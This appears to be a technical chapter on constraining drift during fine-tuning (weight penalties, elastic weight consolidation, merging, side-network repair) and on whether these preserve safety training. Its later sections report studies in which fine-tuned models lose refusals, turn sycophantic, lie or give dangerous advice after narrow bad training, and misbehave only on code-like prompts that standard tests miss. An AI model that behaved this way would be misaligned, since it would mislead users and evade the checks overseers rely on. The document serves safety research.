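Another approach is to penalise the distance from the starting weights directly. If d is the list of changes to the individual weights, an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ dᵢ²

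When Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen on the invented authors, the penalty reduced its average drop on the general tests from 9.6 to 5.4 points with no loss of new knowledge. The penalty made no difference on chemistry and hardly changed the general scores on MedCalc. After training on Galician, Qwen's scores fell further with the penalty (18.6 points) than without it (14.3). The study used only one penalty strength (λ = 0.001), taken from an earlier paper, so a stronger one might do more.

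The L2 penalty treats every weight equally, though some affect the output far more than others. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes more strongly in the weights that matter most to the old task. The penalty strengths come from an approximation to the KL divergence.

For a small change d, the log-probability of an answer y changes by approximately:

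ln new(y) − ln start(y) ≈ g(y)·d + ½ d′H(y)d

Here g(y) is the gradient of ln start(y) with respect to the weights, H(y) is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d′ is d written as a row. KL(start||new) is minus the average of this change over the starting model's own answers. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of g(y) is zero and the first term disappears. For the same reason, the average of H(y) equals −F, where F is the average of g(y)g(y)′. This leaves:

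KL(start||new) ≈ ½ d′Fd

F is the Fisher information matrix. KL(new||start) has the same approximation, because swapping the two distributions changes only smaller terms. The formula also explains the noise test for sharpness, since noise with variance σ² in every weight produces an average KL of about ½σ² times the sum of F's diagonal entries.

The full matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal:

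penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢᵢ dᵢ²

The developer estimates F on prompts from the old task, so the penalty approximates the drift on those prompts, not on the training prompts.

Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of F can cause large errors. Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect on the output, so that F has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 barely changes the output, and the full formula gives 0.01 nats. Raising both by 1 gives 1.99 nats. The diagonal formula gives 1 nat in both cases.

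The approximation is also inaccurate for large changes, even with the full matrix. In the three-answer example, C starts with a probability of 0.1, so if the only weight is C's logit, F is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Rise in C's logit | New probability of C | ½ d′Fd | KL(start‖new) | KL(new‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 | 0.00047 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.073 |
| 6.8 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

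The error is far worse for unlikely tokens. For a token with probability 0.0001 under the starting model, F is also about 0.0001. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.004 nats, but KL(start||new) is 0.69 and KL(new||start) is 3.9. SFT makes its largest updates on such tokens, so the penalty can badly underestimate the drift when the new task contains surprising text. This may partly explain why, in the digit experiment, a weighted distance of this kind predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

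### Averaging with the starting model

The developer can also fine-tune without any restriction and then move the weights part of the way back:

merged weights = (1 − α) × starting weights + α × fine-tuned weights

At α = 0.5, halfway between the base and fine-tuned weights, the change d is half as large, so the quadratic estimate of drift, ½ d′Fd, is a quarter as large. If the new task's loss is also quadratic, with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights, the halfway model keeps three-quarters of the improvement.

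Averaging was less impressive on MedCalc. At the higher learning rate, it raised the general score from 38.1 to 64.4 but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8 to 40.1. Plain SFT at the lower learning rate did better than averaging on both scores, with 69.2 and 53.4. A correct MedCalc answer takes several steps, so a moderate loss of skill at each step can ruin many answers.

In Prashant and colleagues' experiments, the averaged models (α = 0.5) forgot more than the ordinary SFT models. Over the six runs, the changes in general score added up to −75.6 points for averaging and −61.9 for SFT. This is probably because the researchers chose each method's settings for the best score on the new task. For averaging, this would favour runs that moved so far from the base model that even the halfway model had learned the task.

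Merging can also combine several fine-tuned models by adding their weight changes to the same starting weights. If two changes d₁ and d₂ are small, the drift of the merged model is approximately:

½ d₁′Fd₁ + ½ d₂′Fd₂ + d₁′Fd₂

The first two terms are the drifts of the separate models. The third is positive when both changes push the output in the same direction, so merging two models that each stay close to the starting model can produce one that is further from it than you would expect from their separate drifts.

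### Repairing a model without changing its weights

In HyperRepair, Tang and colleagues' side-network method, a gate with a value between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correction. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the new task, so the correction should switch off where the fine-tuned model already performs well.

Training a separate side network for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute, so the researchers trained side networks for models tuned on nine tasks, then trained another network to generate a side network's weights from a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model. The fingerprint records how the model's hidden states on 150 general prompts differ from the base model's. A new model tuned from the same base model then needs only a fingerprint and one pass through the generator.

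The table gives average scores on the 15 general tests for models tuned on three tasks that the generator was not trained on. The pruning method removes some of the weight changes after fine-tuning. The figures for the base models, the unrepaired models and pruning on Llama are calculated from the individual scores.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| After LoRA fine-tuning | 54.0 | 45.3 |
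| After pruning | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| After HyperRepair | 61.2 | 51.2 |

The repaired models kept 99.5% of their score on the new tasks and reached 93.4% of the base models' general score. The unrepaired models were already at 82%, so the 93.4% figure makes the repair look more effective than it was. The repair recovered about three-quarters of the lost general-score points on Qwen and about half on Llama.

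Some of the improvement goes beyond recovery. After training on contract clauses, the repaired Qwen model scored 65.4 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 51.4 for the base model. The side network had learned from labelled general examples, so it could improve on the base model as well as undo damage. The fingerprint also matters less than expected from the design. When Tang and colleagues gave all the Qwen models the same side network, the average general score fell by only 2.2 points, and most of the improvement remained.

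## Do these constraints preserve safety training?

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and correct users who are wrong. Later fine-tuning can weaken these behaviors along with general ability, even when the new data is unrelated to them. Drift penalties and added examples can prevent much of the damage, but they mainly preserve behavior on the kinds of prompts they cover. Keeping a model close to its starting point also tends to preserve any safety flaws it already had.

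### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safety training. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the replies were. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

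One possible reason is ordinary forgetting. Another is that almost every request in such a dataset gets a helpful answer, and because the same weights handle all requests, the model also becomes more likely to answer those it used to refuse.

Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the starting rate. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model was trained for safety with RLHF, which a few refusal examples may not replace.

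Elcock and colleagues measured much more than refusals. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on maths or programming problems and measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and stated willingness to accept correction or shutdown. SFT changed the scores by an average of 5.0 points in either direction, and individual changes ranged from −26.0 to +18.4. About as many scores improved as got worse. Reinforcement learning changed them by only 1.5 points, though those runs also had a small drift penalty and a lower learning rate.

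Two of the models were trained using SFT with an added penalty on KL(new||start). The last column shows how many scores were classed as shifted by a statistical test with a 5-point margin.

| β | Average change in score | Shifted scores, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change. Elcock and colleagues ran each setting only once. They don't report maths or programming scores for each β, so how much the penalty reduced learning is unknown.

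The models' internal states changed along with their behaviour. For seven traits, the researchers compared the hidden states for examples with and without the trait, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. SFT often moved the two groups closer together. Across the trained models, the size of this shift correlated with the change in behaviour, from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. The penalty partly preserved the separation. In one model trained on maths, the distance between refusal and non-refusal examples was 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher β.

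### Narrow bad examples can spread

Training on bad examples can cause new misbehavior as well as weaken earlier safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on programming answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. GPT-4o then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for teaching. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that the teaching request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write flawed code.

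How often the model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, misbehaved in both of their training runs.

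*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the opposite pattern, with broad misbehaviour in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters. Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of subtly bad answers. It misbehaved in 4% of its general replies after training on flawed code, but in 20% to 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

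Schreiber and Goldstein found that the broad misbehaviour appears late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, they could have stopped training earlier, when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code. This is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that there was no difference.

Elcock and colleagues are more pessimistic about early stopping, because in their runs much of the drift had already happened by the time the model had learned the task. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding, because they subtract whatever change harmless training on secure code also causes and so count only the extra harm from bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that behaved better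 at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping early may therefore work because the model fits the bad examples less closely, even if its score on the task has nearly levelled off.

Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on other tasks. One explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training. As this explanation predicts, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at first got worse by a larger amount (a correlation of −0.60), but they concede that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues instead that the training activates a persona already represented in the starting model. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a model's hidden states before the narrow training predicted how well it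 would behave on particular questions afterwards.

A third explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment in one field only. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that it requires a smaller change in the model's weights. General misalignment is also more stable. A KL penalty suppressed it, but a little further training without the penalty let the misbehaviour spread again.

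If this is right, misbehaving everywhere takes a smaller change in the model's weights than misbehaving only on medical questions, even though the narrower misbehaviour changes far fewer of its replies. A developer who limits only the distance in weights could therefore favour the worse outcome, misbehaviour everywhere. Penalising changes in the model's replies to unrelated prompts works against that outcome.

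### Comparing the defences

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was a KL penalty on the training examples themselves, and another was a penalty on changes in the hidden states. They also tried mixing in harmless instruction examples equal to 5% of the data, which they either drew at random or selected with this score:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

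Here ε is a small constant that keeps examples with very low losses from dominating. The score is higher for replies that are likely under an aligned model and unlikely under misaligned ones. The misaligned models came from the other three topics, so the selection didn't require seeing the bad data in advance. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the model's general replies less coherent.

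The table averages the results over the four kinds of bad answers. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned replies to general questions, and "narrow" is the same percentage for questions on the topic of the training data.

| Method | Broad | Narrow | Incoherent general replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| SFT | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Hidden-state penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
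| Random harmless examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the broad misbehaviour but also almost half of the narrow misbehaviour. Kaczér and colleagues count the second effect as a drawback, because a company that offers fine-tuning to customers needs a defence that still lets models learn unusual but legitimate behaviour.

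They tested this with algebra problems in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, however, the model with the penalty got 44.6% correct, against 41.6% for SFT. The answers were phrases from a passage in the prompt, so that task may require a smaller shift than giving a plus sign a new meaning.

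Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples, which let the model learn the narrow task in full and reduced broad misbehaviour more than any other method in the table. But the model gave incoherent replies about ten times as often with them as with the KL penalty. Each result also comes from a single run, and the standard test may be misleading. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traced much of the disagreement between studies of mixing in harmless data to the test's short prompts. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misbehaviour.

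### Why a penalty can protect more than examples do

A developer can also apply the KL penalty only to a separate set of examples of good behaviour, which leaves the model free to learn the new task. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless replies to protect its behaviour elsewhere. They compared seven methods, including mixing the examples into the training data, giving them extra weight, and restricting the gradients or hidden states.

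Mixing the 300 examples into the fine-tuning data didn't prevent the broad misbehaviour unless they had so much weight that the model learned less of the task. A penalty on KL(new||start), measured on the same examples, gave a better trade-off than mixing or the more elaborate methods.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data trains the model to reproduce particular replies. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request in one wording with probability 0.60, refuses in another wording with probability 0.39, and complies with probability 0.01. If the added example uses the second wording, its loss is 0.94 nats. Switching entirely from the first wording to the second would remove 0.93 nats of that loss but leave the probability of complying at 0.01, so almost all the model can learn from the example is phrasing.

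A KL penalty also applies to replies that aren't in the examples, so here it would resist both the change in wording and any increase in compliance.

The difference would probably shrink if the added replies were samples from the starting model, since ordinary training on such samples also penalises drift. The researchers did not try this. Their examples came from a preference dataset, and some of the "good" replies were only better than the rejected ones.

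The protection faded as the examples became less similar to the prompts that needed it. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, the answer was right and the assistant agreed. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, including wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. Examples of the assistant correcting users about divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong divisors, but examples of corrections about capital cities didn't. The results varied a lot between runs, so small differences between methods in this experiment mean little.

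An artificial task showed the same pattern more clearly. The same model learned to assign colours to points, with the same rule for trigger words from seven categories, such as words for positive emotions. When the researchers trained it with the colours reversed for positive-emotion words only, accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data preserved accuracy on that word and little else. Adding five words also raised accuracy on the rest of their category and, to some extent, on other categories.

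Shared weights would explain this, because protective and harmful examples both mostly affect prompts that the model represents similarly to them, and a few hundred examples can't resemble every prompt a model might receive.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

A defence can also make misbehaviour rarer without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of replies were misaligned, even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the programming tasks, the rate was 22.3% with 20% flawed code and 25.0% with 90%.

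Training on the flawed code first and harmless chat afterwards worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate on code-like prompts was down to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate on the standard questions. A developer who ran only the standard test would have considered both models safe.

Dubiński and colleagues didn't test KL penalties. A penalty measured only on unrelated prompts could well leave the same gap, because it doesn't cover prompts that resemble the training data. A penalty on the training prompts would cover them, but that kind of penalty stopped Kaczér and colleagues' model from learning the swapped operators.

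Average drift can stay near zero despite a change of this kind. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful reply from 1% to 99% on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats on that prompt (in either direction) but averages only 0.00045 nats over all prompts. A developer who measured drift on 1,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing every affected prompt.

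Averaging over tokens can also hide a large change in behavior. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. If the first token shifts by 4.5 nats and the model continues from there as it would have before fine-tuning, the average over a 400-token reply is only 0.011 nats per token, even though the whole reply is different.

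A penalty can instead concentrate on the tokens that matter most. The 2024 paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that protects the first positions of the reply, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL term only at safety-related tokens:

loss = cross-entropy on all reply tokens + 3 × KL on safety-related tokens

This lets the model change the rest of its reply, so a strong penalty doesn't necessarily prevent it from learning the new task. The approach depends on identifying the right tokens.

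A KL estimate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse harmful requests. Every training prompt included a safety instruction, and the average KL estimate stayed below 0.002 during training. They point out that this estimate doesn't measure how far the model has moved when a user leaves the instruction out. When they tested the model without the instruction, training had little visible effect on safety, with the share of unsafe replies going from 15.4% to 15.3%.

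### Closeness to a flawed model

Even a guarantee that covers the right prompts is relative to the reference model. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies the looser form of the earlier bound on average scores to harm, scored from 0 to 1:

harm(new) ≤ harm(reference) + √(2 × KL)

If 15% of the reference model's replies are harmful, the limit on the new model's rate of harmful replies is 15% even at a KL of zero, because the two models then behave identically.

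Which model a constraint uses as its reference can therefore matter more than how close the fine-tuned model stays to it. Latif and colleagues found that the base model of OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 3.0% after SFT for general instructions and 3.9% at the end of that line of training. A fine-tuned assistant that stayed close to that final checkpoint would keep most of its caution, but a penalty that pulled it back towards the base model could remove that caution.

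Staying close also limits improvement, as Latif and colleagues note, but doesn't rule it out. In another experiment, they used evolution strategies, the method based on random weight changes, to train VibeThinker-3B to refuse harmful requests but still help with harmless ones. This lowered the share of unsafe replies from 15.4% to 13.8%. When they also pulled the weights slightly back towards their starting values at every step, the share fell to 9.9%. The pull may have cancelled random movement unrelated to the reward. They ran each version once, and the same AI judge provided the reward and scored the final test.

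A reference model may also be only an imitation of the behaviour people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a model can be close to the imitation without being close to the original. Suppose a trusted person would never take some harmful action, but a model that imitates this person takes it 1% of the time. KL(person||imitation) is only 0.01 nats. If a new model takes the action 5% of the time, KL(new||imitation) is still only 0.04 nats, but KL(new||person) is infinite.

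They expect the problem to be worst in unfamiliar situations. An ideal imitator must leave some probability that the person would behave strangely after an event that has never happened before, because such a person would have produced the same data so far. This probability is higher if the strange behaviour is simple to describe. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it a weight of at least about one in a million. A policy that makes the switch then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 14 nats, however long it runs.

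Cohen and colleagues prove this for an agent that seeks reward and could exploit the leftover probability. SFT has no such reward, so this part of the argument applies mainly to reinforcement learning. They suggest using a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of one that assigns some probability to everything the person might do. They couldn't test the version with formal guarantees because it requires too much computation.
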